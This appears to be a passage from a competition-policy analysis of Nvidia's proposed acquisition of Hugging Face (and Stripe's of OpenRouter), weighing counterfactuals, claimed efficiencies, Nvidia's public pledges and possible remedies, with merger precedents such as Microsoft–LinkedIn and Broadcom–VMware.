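Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue told CNBC that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility", as The Daily Upside reports. An S&P Global analyst told Axios that the company probably needed more money to grow. According to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue also wants to reach 100 million users within a few years, up from 18 million. He said Nvidia's support would help the company "get there faster", which does not imply that it would fail without the deal.

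The founders' argument is harder to sustain because Hugging Face reportedly refused $500 million from Nvidia in 2025. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, writes that the investment would have valued the company at $7 billion and made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder. Delangue did not confirm the offer and said that reports of the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality". But the company had told the Financial Times that it did not want a single "dominant" investor, so the report is probably broadly correct. Officials can check by asking for the written offer.

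At that valuation, $500 million would have bought about 7 percent of Hugging Face, and it was more than the company had ever raised. Hugging Face could refuse those terms because it was not short of willing investors. Its need for funding may have grown since then, especially after the break-in in July 2026. But it was already close to profitability, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* describes a staff of only 250, a new storage business and a partnership with the chipmaker Qualcomm.

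Nvidia's case is weakest if Hugging Face would otherwise have stayed independent, because an independent Hugging Face gains little from developers choosing one company's chips over another's. Any favouritism towards Nvidia's chips after the deal would then count as harm caused by the deal. Nvidia's best reply is that an independent Hugging Face, if short of money, would first cut the work with the fewest users, which could well include support for rivals' chips. Hugging Face's budgets from before the talks would show whether it was planning such cuts.

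#### A public listing

A stock market listing would raise money without giving one chipmaker control. But public shareholders would want profits, so Hugging Face might limit free storage or charge for heavy downloads. Nvidia could afford to run the site at a loss because it makes its money from chips. The deal might therefore keep users' costs lower than a listing would, but make the site less neutral between hardware makers.

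Hugging Face's revenue was small for a stock-market listing, so this alternative to the deal was probably a few years away. Officials should give it weight only if the company had begun to prepare, for instance by hiring banks.

#### Another buyer

Press reports named Salesforce, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as other possible buyers, and Delangue said Hugging Face had turned down "quite a lot of offers" over the years. Salesforce sells business software, not chips, and its venture arm led Hugging Face's 2023 funding round. If Salesforce would have bought Hugging Face without the Nvidia deal, Nvidia's case is nearly as weak as it would be if Hugging Face had stayed independent.

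The other three companies design their own AI chips and sell access to models. Google also owns Kaggle, a rival hub, and Microsoft owns GitHub. A Hugging Face owned by Google might favour Google's chips and its closed Gemini models. SiliconANGLE points out that Nvidia doesn't depend on the success of any one model, because it profits when many models run in many places. If Google was the likely alternative buyer, Nvidia's purchase could be better for competition among models. It would probably still be worse for competition among chips, since favouring Google's chips would at least help a challenger to Nvidia, the dominant firm.

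Officials should not compare the deal with another sale that they would probably have prohibited too. Nvidia also cannot use the failing-firm defence, which allows a harmful merger if the target would otherwise collapse. American agencies require a grave probability of failure, little hope of reorganisation and no other available buyer. Hugging Face doesn't appear to meet any of these conditions.

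### Nvidia's claimed benefits

If officials expect a deal to cause harm, the companies can argue that its benefits outweigh the harm. In Europe, a benefit must be verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers. Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* explains how the European Commission's April 2026 draft applied these conditions, which it kept from the older guidelines. The Commission has never cleared an otherwise harmful merger because of its benefits alone. American agencies apply much the same conditions.

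Companies must show that they couldn't get a similar benefit through a realistic alternative that does less harm to competition, such as a licence or a joint project. Under the draft, it isn't enough that a merger is the most profitable option, and documents from before the negotiations are preferable.

Nvidia wrote that its engineering and infrastructure "can help improve" the platform's reliability, safety, model evaluation, inference and deployment. It also presented the deal as part of its support for open models.

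| Claim | Specific to the merger? | Verifiable? | Would users gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Doubtful: Hugging Face could rent more servers | Yes, from outages and download speeds | Yes, including free users |
| Safety | Doubtful: it could hire security staff or buy their services | Partly, from records of incidents | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No: Nvidia can already donate tests and computing time | Partly | Only if they trust the results |
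| Cheaper inference | Partly | Yes, from prices | Customers of Hugging Face's own hosting |
| Investment in open models | Doubtful: Nvidia already invests heavily | Yes, from budgets | Yes, but perhaps mostly on Nvidia's chips |

Better reliability is the easiest claimed benefit to put in a form officials could check. If the site now works 99.5 percent of the time, it is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. Raising that to 99.9 percent would cut the downtime to 43 minutes. Nvidia would still have to explain why Hugging Face couldn't achieve this by spending more on servers. The draft guidelines count access to finance as a possible benefit only for firms that can't otherwise get it, and Hugging Face's refusal of $500 million suggests that it could raise money without the deal.

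Better model evaluation might not be a benefit, because Nvidia would be evaluating its own models alongside its competitors'. A laboratory whose model did badly on a new test would have reason to question whether Nvidia had designed the test to favor its own models.

Nvidia's strongest claim is that the deal would make inference cheaper. Suppose an hour of chip time costs Nvidia $1 to supply, a host pays Nvidia $3 for it, and the host charges customers $3.60. If the host cuts its price by 20 cents, its margin falls from 60 cents to 40, so it needs 50 percent more sales to earn the same profit. A merged firm's margin would fall from $2.60 to $2.40, so it would need only about 8 percent more sales and would have more reason to cut the price. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation, because one firm replaces two that each add a profit margin.

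The gain would be smaller in practice. If the new customers came from Together AI, which also uses Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would mostly be replacing its own sales. In a shortage, it would also have to take chips away from other buyers. Nvidia could also offer Hugging Face a volume discount without buying the company. Officials could ask why the two firms had never signed such a contract.

Nvidia began investing in open models well before the deal. Forlini reports that the company sees them as a core source of future revenue because large customers, including OpenAI and Amazon, are designing their own chips. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep investing whether or not it owns the hub. Officials would need to see spending plans that depended on the purchase before counting this investment as a benefit of the deal.

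Most of these benefits would also fail to reach some of the customers whom the deal harms. Faster downloads would help everyone, but cheaper hosting on Nvidia's chips does nothing for a university that runs AMD's. Under the draft, benefits outside the harmed market count only if they fully compensate substantially all the customers whom the deal harms. Wolters Kluwer says the basis for this requirement is unclear. It also objects that companies must quantify benefits where they can, while the Commission need not quantify harm. The second objection is fair, and it matters most for deals like this one, where officials would struggle to put a figure on the harm from late software support.

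Delangue argues more broadly that power in AI is concentrating in closed models that companies sell through their own interfaces, SiliconANGLE reports, and he calls an open hub "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform". He is right that open models put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. But the hub already adds to that pressure as an independent company, so Nvidia would have to show that its ownership would make open models noticeably stronger.

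### Stripe's joining of routing and billing

Stripe can argue that combining OpenRouter with its billing software would save AI companies work. A company might charge its customers 2.6 cents for a request that normally costs it 2 cents. If OpenRouter switches to a host that charges 3 cents, the company loses money until somebody notices. A combined system could show the loss immediately or adjust the price automatically.

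This would be useful and fairly easy to verify, for instance by comparing billing errors before and after. But it hardly depends on the merger, since independent software companies connect their services all the time. Stripe would have to show that the connection needed something a contract couldn't provide, such as sharing each company's confidential plans. The customers' own customers might not gain either, if the system raised prices more quickly.

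Lower fees are a better argument if OpenRouter takes its card payments through Stripe. If Stripe keeps half a cent of each dollar it processes, it earns about 53 cents on a $105.50 payment for $100 of model use. As OpenRouter's owner, Stripe could give this up, and OpenRouter's fee would fall from $5.50 to $4.97. Officials could verify the saving from the published price, though OpenRouter might also have negotiated some of it as a volume discount without the deal. The saving matters little unless officials find that the deal harms competition, because a harmless merger needs no benefits to justify it.

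### The case for closer scrutiny

The Trump administration fired Gail Slater as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in February 2026 after she repeatedly clashed with other officials, according to Techdirt's *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026). In an essay that Bologa quotes, Slater argues that AI could raise nearly every classic antitrust problem at once, because a few companies control the infrastructure, the distribution and the products built on them. Her example is a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through prices, access to computing or technical integration.

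Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports that Slater, while still in office, argued that startups face a much lower barrier to entry when they can build on an open model. Together, her arguments are a reason to look closely at who controls the distribution of those models, but they don't show that Nvidia's deal is harmful. Nvidia could quote her in its defence, since it promises to support open models.

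In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) instead examine how much it costs a country when AI suppliers have market power. They imagine a country that buys all its AI from one foreign company. Firms in one part of its economy can use AI to replace unskilled workers. Those workers then look for work in the other part, where more competition for jobs lowers their wages.

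The AI supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises firms' costs, and they pass it on in their prices. The access fee makes it harder to start a firm, so customers have fewer products to choose from. Both fees also leave the country, which lowers national income. The economists combine these effects in one formula for how much better off the country is with AI than without it:

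W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here W is welfare, m is the cost of producing one unit, and Y is national income, with 0 for the economy without AI and 1 for the economy with it. F is the fixed fee firms already pay at home, φ is the access fee, α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products.

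Take α as 0.5 and σ as 3, and suppose AI cuts unit costs by 20 percent. That alone raises welfare by 11.8 percent. An access fee a quarter as large as F multiplies the result by 0.946, because there are fewer firms. If national income also falls by 4 percent, the country still ends up 1.5 percent better off. If it falls by 8 percent, the country is 2.7 percent worse off than it was without AI. (These numbers are only an illustration. In the full model, the fees themselves determine how far income falls.)

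The supplier can typically raise its fees until firms would do as well by going back to the old technology. If a regulator caps only one fee, the supplier raises the other. Displaced workers may suffer what the economists call a "double harm". They lose wages when cheap AI arrives. When its price later rises, they pay more for goods but don't get their old jobs back, because firms still prefer AI.

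The model gives a good reason to care about market power in AI, especially in countries that import most of their AI. It is much less useful for judging a particular merger, because the economists assume a monopolist from the start. If Nvidia used Hugging Face to weaken rival chipmakers, higher chip prices would work like a higher usage fee, but officials would still have to prove that Nvidia could weaken its rivals this way. The economists also acknowledge that open models may limit suppliers' power, and that cutting monopoly profits too far might reduce investment in better AI.

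### The case for restraint

Opponents of early intervention fear that it would slow AI development. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argues that practices that look exclusionary in a young market may prove harmless or useful, and that keeping large firms out of AI could remove an important source of competition. Barnett (2026) finds "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage", largely because AI developers usually work with several platforms without exclusive contracts.

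Barnett's point is strong for OpenRouter but weaker for Nvidia's deal, because publishers who use several hubs still depend on Hugging Face's audience. Waiting also carries risks. Baer and Wheeler, two former senior American regulators, argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets, and the slow French inquiry into Nvidia supports their argument.

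Startup investors worry that blocking acquisitions could reduce funding for new startups. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups, nine fail, and it sells its stake in the tenth for $130 million. The fund makes $30 million. If an authority blocked that sale and the next bidder offered only $90 million, the fund would lose $10 million and might back fewer startups. The size of this effect depends on how far the next offer falls below the blocked one. With several possible buyers, Hugging Face's investors would probably still have made a good profit.

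The American government has also said that it wants to advance AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Federal Trade Commission to review earlier investigations for theories that would unduly burden AI innovation. But the plan also encouraged open models, and Bloomberg Law linked it to Slater's remarks about the value of those models for competition. The Justice Department could therefore cite the goal of advancing AI whether it cleared or challenged Nvidia's deal.

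### What merger law lets an authority count

| Consideration | United States, section 7 | EU Merger Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Better or cheaper service for the customers at risk | Yes, if it meets the conditions | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Stronger competition between open and closed models | Generally not, if the harm is in chips | Only if it fully compensates the harmed chip customers |
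| Profitable exits for startup investors | No | No |
| National leadership in AI | No | Only as scale that leads to stronger competition |
| European sovereignty | No | Only as resilience that customers value |
| Wages of workers whom AI displaces | No | No |

In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that wider economic or social benefits cannot justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. A president's AI policy therefore gives Nvidia no defence in court. The policy can still affect the outcome, because officials choose which cases to bring and which settlements to accept.

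The European Commission's new guidelines give more weight to arguments about scale and innovation. They include an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic mergers that involve innovative startups, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies become "global champions". That argument does little to help Nvidia, which is not European and already has scale.

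Sovereignty and competition are separate aims that can conflict. If Europe's largest cloud company bought all its European rivals, Europe might depend less on American suppliers, but customers would have fewer choices. Both sides of the Hugging Face dispute claim to support sovereignty. Jensen Huang says open models let countries control their own AI, while the civil society organisations that wrote to European authorities fear dependence on Nvidia's chips.

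The Commission can consider sovereignty only to the extent that customers value it, so it can't object to a deal just because a government would prefer a European owner. The draft guidelines treat resilience, including customers' concern about future disruptions, as an aspect of quality. If European hospitals pay extra to keep a second chip supplier, for example, officials can treat the loss of that option as a harm.

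National governments have more freedom, because the Merger Regulation lets them protect interests such as public security even when the Commission has no competition concerns. But this provision covers only deals with an EU dimension, and Nvidia's deal would have one only if the firms obtained a single Commission review. Otherwise, a government worried about sovereignty would have to rely on its own laws, such as those on foreign investment, and explain what Europe would lose if one American company bought another.

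## Choosing between promises, divestiture and prohibition

An authority that expects a deal to harm competition can accept promises about the buyer's future conduct (a behavioural remedy), require a change of ownership (a structural remedy), or try to stop the deal. If it can't prove enough harm, it clears the deal and can still use the ordinary law against monopolies later. The simplest solution would be to hold Nvidia to the public promises it made about Hugging Face on the day it announced the purchase, but that would work only if they cover the conduct officials fear.

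### What Nvidia promised and what it left out

The pledge takes up two short paragraphs of a blog post that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, signed on 3 September 2026. Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It didn't define "open", and a site that accepts AMD's software but takes six weeks longer to review it is arguably still open.

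Nvidia also promised that developers would choose their own models, clouds, hosts, computing platforms and frameworks (basic software for building models, such as PyTorch). Nvidia therefore couldn't ban Google's chips or Mistral's models from the site without breaking its promise. But it could keep the promise and still favour its own products in search results and default settings.

Nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. This rules out a site-wide requirement, but it is less clear how it applies to individual features. If a new tool worked only with CUDA, Nvidia could argue that developers can still build on the site without it.

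Nvidia's promise to support open models "from every model builder" is broad, but "support" might mean only storing the files. A laboratory about to release a model benefits more from an engineer who makes it work in the Transformers library by launch day. Nvidia may be unable to keep even a promise to store the files. According to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's securities filing, the company warned investors that governments could restrict open-source models. Chinese developers account for about a sixth of recent downloads, so an American ban on distributing their models would change the site considerably.

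Nvidia's promise to continue supporting "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development and deployment" is the one closest to officials' main worry. An accelerator is a chip built for work such as AI. Nvidia could meet the literal wording by supporting its own chips and one other make. The word "continue" suggests that support will stay at today's level, but chipmakers release new products almost every year, and Nvidia set no deadline for supporting them.

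Nvidia promised nothing about search order, recommendations, the number of engineers who work on rivals' chips, or its own use of Hugging Face's data. On the day of the announcement, Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models and datasets were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press did, and could design chips around developers' habits. He meant this as a reason for the purchase, not a criticism, but Nvidia could do both without breaking its pledge.

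Doubts about hardware neutrality slightly predate the pledge. While the deal was still a rumour, the analyst firm Futurum Group warned in *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* that ownership by the dominant chipmaker would test Hugging Face's reputation for neutrality. The warning about ownership is reasonable, but it isn't a criticism of Nvidia's promises, which came later.

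### Who stands behind the pledge now

Huang resigned as chief executive and as a director on 11 November 2026. Nvidia announced this the next day and appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. He said the board expected "customer commitments" to continue without interruption, a standard reassurance that probably refers to orders. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in the announcement and didn't mention Hugging Face.

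The top Democrats on two congressional committees then began investigating the Trump administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The investigation covers the administration's conduct, not the pledge.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks executives' promises, lists three promises from Nvidia's securities filing: the site will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading what they choose, and other chipmakers will keep their support. Both Nvidia and Huang promised not to require Nvidia's computing, in the same sentence on the company's corporate blog and on his own social media account. The page attributes this promise to Huang personally because of his post. Nvidia repeated in late October that the platform would support several suppliers of chips and cloud services,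 鲍 reports.

The pledge therefore remains the company's position, but a permanent chief executive could change it and might feel less attached to it than the predecessor who signed it.

### From a blog post to a binding commitment

AMD couldn't easily sue Nvidia for breaking the pledge, because the two companies have no contract about it. Investors could sue over a securities filing, but they would generally have to show that the statement was misleading when Nvidia made it, not just that Nvidia later changed its plans. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, though it would struggle to prove that "open platform" included a deadline for software updates.

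Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows that companies may not keep a public promise after a deal. When Facebook bought the service in 2014, both companies assured users that its privacy practices would not change. Two years later, WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information during the merger review, rather than for breaking the promise. It left the merger clearance in place, so Facebook kept WhatsApp.

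A binding commitment specifies who can enforce it and what happens if it is breached. In the EU, the Commission attaches commitments to its decision to clear the deal. If a company breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, withdraw the clearance. In the United States, the Justice Department can settle a case through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. The public has 60 days to comment before the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. A company that later disobeys the order is in contempt of court.

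German law, which may well apply to the deal, forbids the competition authority from accepting conditions that require continuous supervision of a company's conduct. If the authority found harm, it would need a remedy that changes the structure of the business, or it could ask the European Commission to take the case.

### Terms that somebody can check

The table turns Nvidia's general promises into commitments that officials could test, and adds commitments that those promises leave out. The thresholds are illustrative. An authority would base the real ones on Hugging Face's records from before the deal.

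| Promise | Measure | Threshold | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for rival chips arrives as soon as support for Nvidia's | Working days from a submission that passes the public tests to its release | Rivals' average at most 5 days longer than Nvidia's; no delay above 20 days | An engineer on the trustee's staff, using GitHub's records | A fine for each extra day |
| Hugging Face keeps working on rival chips | Engineers' hours on each make of chip | At least the average of the two years before the deal | The trustee, using staffing records | Nvidia pays outside engineers to make up the hours |
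| Search and recommendations follow published rules | Factors in the ranking software; repeated test searches | No preference for Nvidia's models or formats; 30 days' notice of changes | An auditor with access to the code | Reversal within two days, and a fine |
| Suggested machines suit the customer | Price of the suggested machine against the cheapest of equal speed | The cheapest in at least 95 percent of a monthly sample | The trustee | A refund of the difference |
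| Usage data stays within Hugging Face | Logs of who opened customers' records | No access for Nvidia's sales, chip-design or investment staff | An outside security firm | A fine, and notice to the affected customer |
| Anyone may copy the public hub in bulk | Share of new public files available within a day | At least 99 percent | Other hubs, which report failures to the trustee | A daily fine until access returns |

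Companies can meet a target without delivering what the authority wanted. Nvidia could equalise release dates by holding back support for its own chips, which would help nobody, so the first commitment also needs an absolute limit. An average can hide one long delay to the most popular model of the year. Rivals could also cheat, for instance by submitting unfinished code and complaining when Hugging Face rejected it, so the clock should start only when a submission passes tests that everyone can see.

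If Hugging Face published its whole ranking formula, spammers would use it to push worthless models up the list. It could instead publish the main factors and show the code only to the auditor. It would also need permission to respond to an attack immediately instead of giving 30 days' notice.

The data firewall would have to cover employees who change jobs. An engineer who has seen AMD's unreleased chip would still know about it after joining Nvidia's design team, so the commitment could require a one-year gap between the two jobs. This is probably the hardest promise in the table to enforce, because logs would not capture a conversation over lunch.

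Bulk copying would help another company start a rival hub if Hugging Face got worse. If its public files came to 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), copying them once over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 46 days. Storing them at 2 cents per gigabyte would cost $1 million a month. Few companies would pay that, but a rival could begin with the few thousand models that account for half of all downloads. The right to copy should also cover download counts and the links between original and adapted models. Comments contain personal data and would need separate rules.

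Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter would need a much shorter list. If officials found that Stripe planned to favour Metronome, they could require OpenRouter to send usage records to rival billing services at the same time and in the same detail as it sends them to Metronome.

### Duration, trustees and disputes

A commitment should last until customers no longer need it, which is hard to predict in AI. Five years might cover several generations of chips, but a student might take longer than that to get from a first project to a senior job that involves buying hardware. Ten years could leave Hugging Face following rules about software that nobody uses. A sensible compromise is a ten-year term with a review after five years and a right to end it early if another hub gains a large share of downloads.

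Officials rarely supervise commitments themselves. They approve a monitoring trustee, an independent firm or expert who inspects records, interviews staff and reports to the authority, often every six months. The company pays the trustee, which creates a conflict of interest, but it can't dismiss the trustee without the authority's consent. Accountants often do this work, but for an AI platform the trustee would also need engineers who could tell whether a delay was deliberate or caused by a difficult bug.

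AMD, Intel and the independent hosts would probably notice many breaches before the trustee did. A dispute procedure lets them complain without waiting for officials to open a case. Typically the complainant presents initial evidence, the company must then prove that it complied, and an arbitrator decides if they can't agree. Speed matters more than usual for Hugging Face because an arbitration is useless if it outlasts a new model's popularity. The arbitrator should therefore be able to order temporary support within about ten working days.

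Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. A company that considers only money will break a commitment if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the rough estimate earlier, rivals might lose $600 million of chip sales a year to Nvidia, which would gain about $440 million at a gross margin of 73 percent. If Nvidia had an even chance of escaping detection, the fine would have to exceed $880 million a year. The EU's maximum fine for Nvidia would be over $20 billion, which is more than enough.

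American decrees have sometimes set much smaller penalties. In 2010 the Justice Department let the concert promoter Live Nation buy Ticketmaster on condition that it didn't retaliate against venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said Live Nation had repeatedly retaliated. The two sides extended the decree and added an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation. In 2024 the department sued to break the company up. Officials would have to prove about 880 violations a year at $1 million each to deter Nvidia in the example.

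### How earlier commitments have fared

#### Microsoft and LinkedIn

In December 2016, the European Commission approved Microsoft's $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn, on conditions that lasted five years. Officials feared that Microsoft would install LinkedIn on Windows computers and build it into Office, while denying rivals such as Germany's Xing the same connections to Office. Microsoft had to let computer makers choose not to install LinkedIn and let users remove it. It also had to maintain rival networks' existing connections to Office and give them access to a service that lets software read users' contacts and calendars with their consent.

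These terms were specific enough to check, since anyone could see whether a new computer came with LinkedIn installed. No authority has publicly found a breach. They are the best model for a commitment about Hugging Face's defaults. But Xing has since changed from a social network into a jobs site, which shows that a rival can keep its access to a platform and still lose its customers. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because LinkedIn's worldwide membership would have attracted German users under any owner.

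#### Nvidia and Mellanox

Nvidia made commitments to China's market regulator when it bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment that connects servers, for about $7 billion in April 2020. The European Commission had cleared the deal without conditions. In China, Nvidia had to supply customers on fair terms and could not make them buy its chips and Mellanox's equipment together. It also had to keep each product working with other companies' products and give rivals technical information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of receiving it. After six years, Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions.

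In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and Chinese competition law. It didn't publish its evidence or say which conditions had been broken. Nvidia said it obeyed the law in all respects. American export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, which may have made the supply condition impossible to meet in full. The announcement came during trade talks between the two governments, and two months later the White House said China had agreed to end such investigations of American chip companies.

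The finding is poor evidence that Nvidia breaks its promises, though opponents of the Hugging Face deal will cite it as proof. It is better evidence of two weaknesses in commitments. First, governments can make conflicting demands on the same company, so the terms should provide for such conflicts, especially if Washington might restrict Chinese models. Second, other authorities can learn almost nothing about how the company behaved from a finding without published reasons.

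#### Broadcom and VMware

In July 2023 the European Commission approved Broadcom's $61 billion purchase of VMware, whose software divides one server into several virtual ones. Broadcom made cards that link servers to storage, and Marvell was its only serious rival. Officials feared that Broadcom would make VMware's software work badly with Marvell's cards.

Broadcom's commitments were unusually detailed. For ten years it had to give Marvell, and any new competitor, the same technical access and support as its own card business. It had to release the source code of its card drivers (the programs that let a computer use the cards) and separate the staff who certified rivals' products from the staff who made its own. A trustee would monitor compliance, and there would be a fast procedure for disputes. Most of these terms could apply to Hugging Face almost unchanged, with AMD in Marvell's place.

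The complaints that followed were instead about licensing and prices. Broadcom stopped selling permanent VMware licences and moved customers to subscriptions that bundled several products. European cloud companies reported that some of their costs had risen more than tenfold. In July 2025 their association, CISPE, asked the EU's General Court to annul the clearance. Broadcom says it simplified a confusing range of products and moved to a normal way of selling software.

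The commitments didn't cover licence terms because the Commission had found a danger only to makers of storage cards. The Commission may have been right about the limits of merger law, since an independent VMware could also have raised its prices. But customers who had read only that the deal came with strong conditions would have expected more protection than they got. Similarly, Nvidia could start charging for downloads even if every commitment in the table above worked as intended.

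### How American courts treat promises

If the Justice Department sued, Nvidia could put its promises before the judge even if the department had rejected them. Lawyers call this "litigating the fix", and it worked for AT&T when it bought Time Warner. Time Warner's television business offered about a thousand distributors seven years of arbitration over prices and promised not to withdraw its channels during a dispute. The trial judge and the appeals court both counted the offer in AT&T's favour.

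A promise about data has also succeeded. In 2022 the Justice Department tried to stop UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare, which processed rival insurers' claims. The department argued that UnitedHealth would exploit the rivals' data. Judge Carl Nichols disagreed, partly because UnitedHealth already kept such data separate and would lose a lot of revenue from rival insurers if it stopped. Nvidia could also promise to keep rivals' data separate, but the financial argument is weak in its case because losing all of Hugging Face's revenue would barely affect its finances.

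The leading appeal ruling on such offers is *Illumina v. FTC* (2023), the American half of the dispute over Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail. Illumina offered Grail's rivals 12-year contracts that guaranteed access to its sequencing machines on the same terms as Grail, with independent audits and arbitration. The Federal Trade Commission's members still ordered it to sell Grail, holding that the offer had to restore competition to its pre-deal level.

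The federal appeals court in New Orleans decided that this standard was too demanding. Illumina had to show only that its offer reduced the harm enough that the deal was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially. The court accepted most of the agency's other findings and sent the case back for a new decision. Illumina announced two days later that it would give up Grail, so the agency never decided whether the offer met the easier standard.

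The difference could matter to Nvidia. Suppose its promises would cut rivals' lost sales from $600 million a year to $120 million, or about 0.3 percent of their sales. The remaining loss would be enough to defeat the offer under the agency's approach, but under the court's approach Nvidia would win if the judge thought $120 million was too little to weaken competition substantially. The ruling binds federal judges only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but judges elsewhere may follow it.

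In each of these cases the company offered more than a public statement. Illumina's rivals could sign an enforceable contract, and UnitedHealth could show the judge rules that its staff already followed. If Nvidia expects a lawsuit, it should offer contracts to AMD, Intel and the independent hosts now, because a judge will have reason to distrust promises made a week before trial.

### Selling hosting or separating the libraries

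The European Commission generally prefers structural remedies because they need little supervision after the sale. Hosted inference is the easiest Hugging Face business to separate. A new owner would have no special reason to suggest Nvidia's chips to customers, and Nvidia would have no hosting business to favour over Together AI or Fireworks AI.

But selling the hosting business would do nothing about search results, shared libraries or the hub's data. The business gets many of its customers from buttons on the hub's model pages. A buyer would depend on Nvidia to keep those buttons in place, and without them might get little more than rented machines. The hub would also lose income and rely more on Nvidia's money. This remedy makes sense only if officials find that hosting itself is the problem, and the current evidence suggests it is not.

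Placing Transformers and the related libraries in an independent foundation would deal directly with the most plausible harm. Meta transferred PyTorch to a similar foundation in 2022, with founding members including AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. For Hugging Face, the foundation would need to own the libraries' names and control their releases. It should also control the default address from which the libraries download models, so that it could add other hubs.

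This remedy's weakness is that somebody has to employ the engineers. Meta still pays many of the people who work on PyTorch. If Hugging Face's engineers stayed at Nvidia, the foundation could approve AMD's code but couldn't make the engineers write any. It would therefore need its own staff and money. Thirty engineers at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the purchase price. Nvidia could pay ten years' costs in advance, so it couldn't threaten to withdraw funding.

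Nvidia could fairly object that a committee of competitors may take months to agree on changes that Hugging Face now makes in an afternoon. The delay would hurt users, including those who use AMD's chips. A small board with independent directors would reduce this risk. If officials can show harm only through the libraries, a well-funded foundation is a more convincing remedy than a promise of equal treatment, and it might also satisfy the German rule against continuous supervision. Officials would still need the wall around data, because the foundation wouldn't control the hub.

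### Prohibition

Prohibition would leave Hugging Face with an owner that doesn't profit from a particular make of chip. Nobody would have to measure delays or inspect Nvidia's staffing for ten years. Prohibition would also protect against tactics that officials failed to foresee, such as the changes to VMware's licences, which matters because Hugging Face's products may look quite different in three years.

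Blocking the deal would deny users any real benefits it might bring, and an American agency would have to persuade a judge that rivals' losses would weaken competition for chips. On the public evidence, it would probably struggle to do so. The judge might also ask why a foundation and a data wall wouldn't be enough.

Nvidia would still have influence over Hugging Face if the deal were blocked. Futurum Group reports that Nvidia has held a minority stake since August 2023. Nvidia could keep that stake, contribute engineers, or pay for features that suit its chips. Hugging Face could refuse such offers, as it reportedly did in 2025. That ability to refuse is the main difference between having Nvidia as an investor and having it as an owner. Prohibition is the right choice if officials find documents that show a plan to weaken rivals, because a company with such a plan would look for gaps in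 any list of promises.

### Clearance and ordinary enforcement

An authority could also clear the deal and act later if Nvidia abused its position. This avoids punishing a company for something it may never do, and lets officials judge actual delays instead of predicted ones. Nvidia also knows that officials are watching, since the Justice Department is continuing its years-long investigation of the company's wider practices while it reviews the deal, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026).

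The length of that investigation is also the best argument against waiting. 鲍 notes that such inquiries often pass from one administration to the next. By the time officials won a case, Hugging Face's engineers and systems might be too mixed with Nvidia's to separate. An authority could reduce this danger by requiring Nvidia to keep the businesses separable for a few years, though that would also delay some of the benefits.

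American law has a more basic gap, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that, with narrow exceptions, even a monopolist has no duty to help its competitors. If Nvidia took longer to support AMD's chips, a court might well find the delay legal. An official who thinks such a delay would be harmful therefore can't assume there will be another chance to stop it.

European law would help rivals more. Google had refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without access, provided that the dominant company built its platform for others to use. Hugging Face is plainly such a platform. AMD would still have to show that Hugging Face was dominant among model hubs, and Nvidia could defend a delay if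 it had a genuine technical reason. Such cases can also be slow. The Italian company had asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the ruling.
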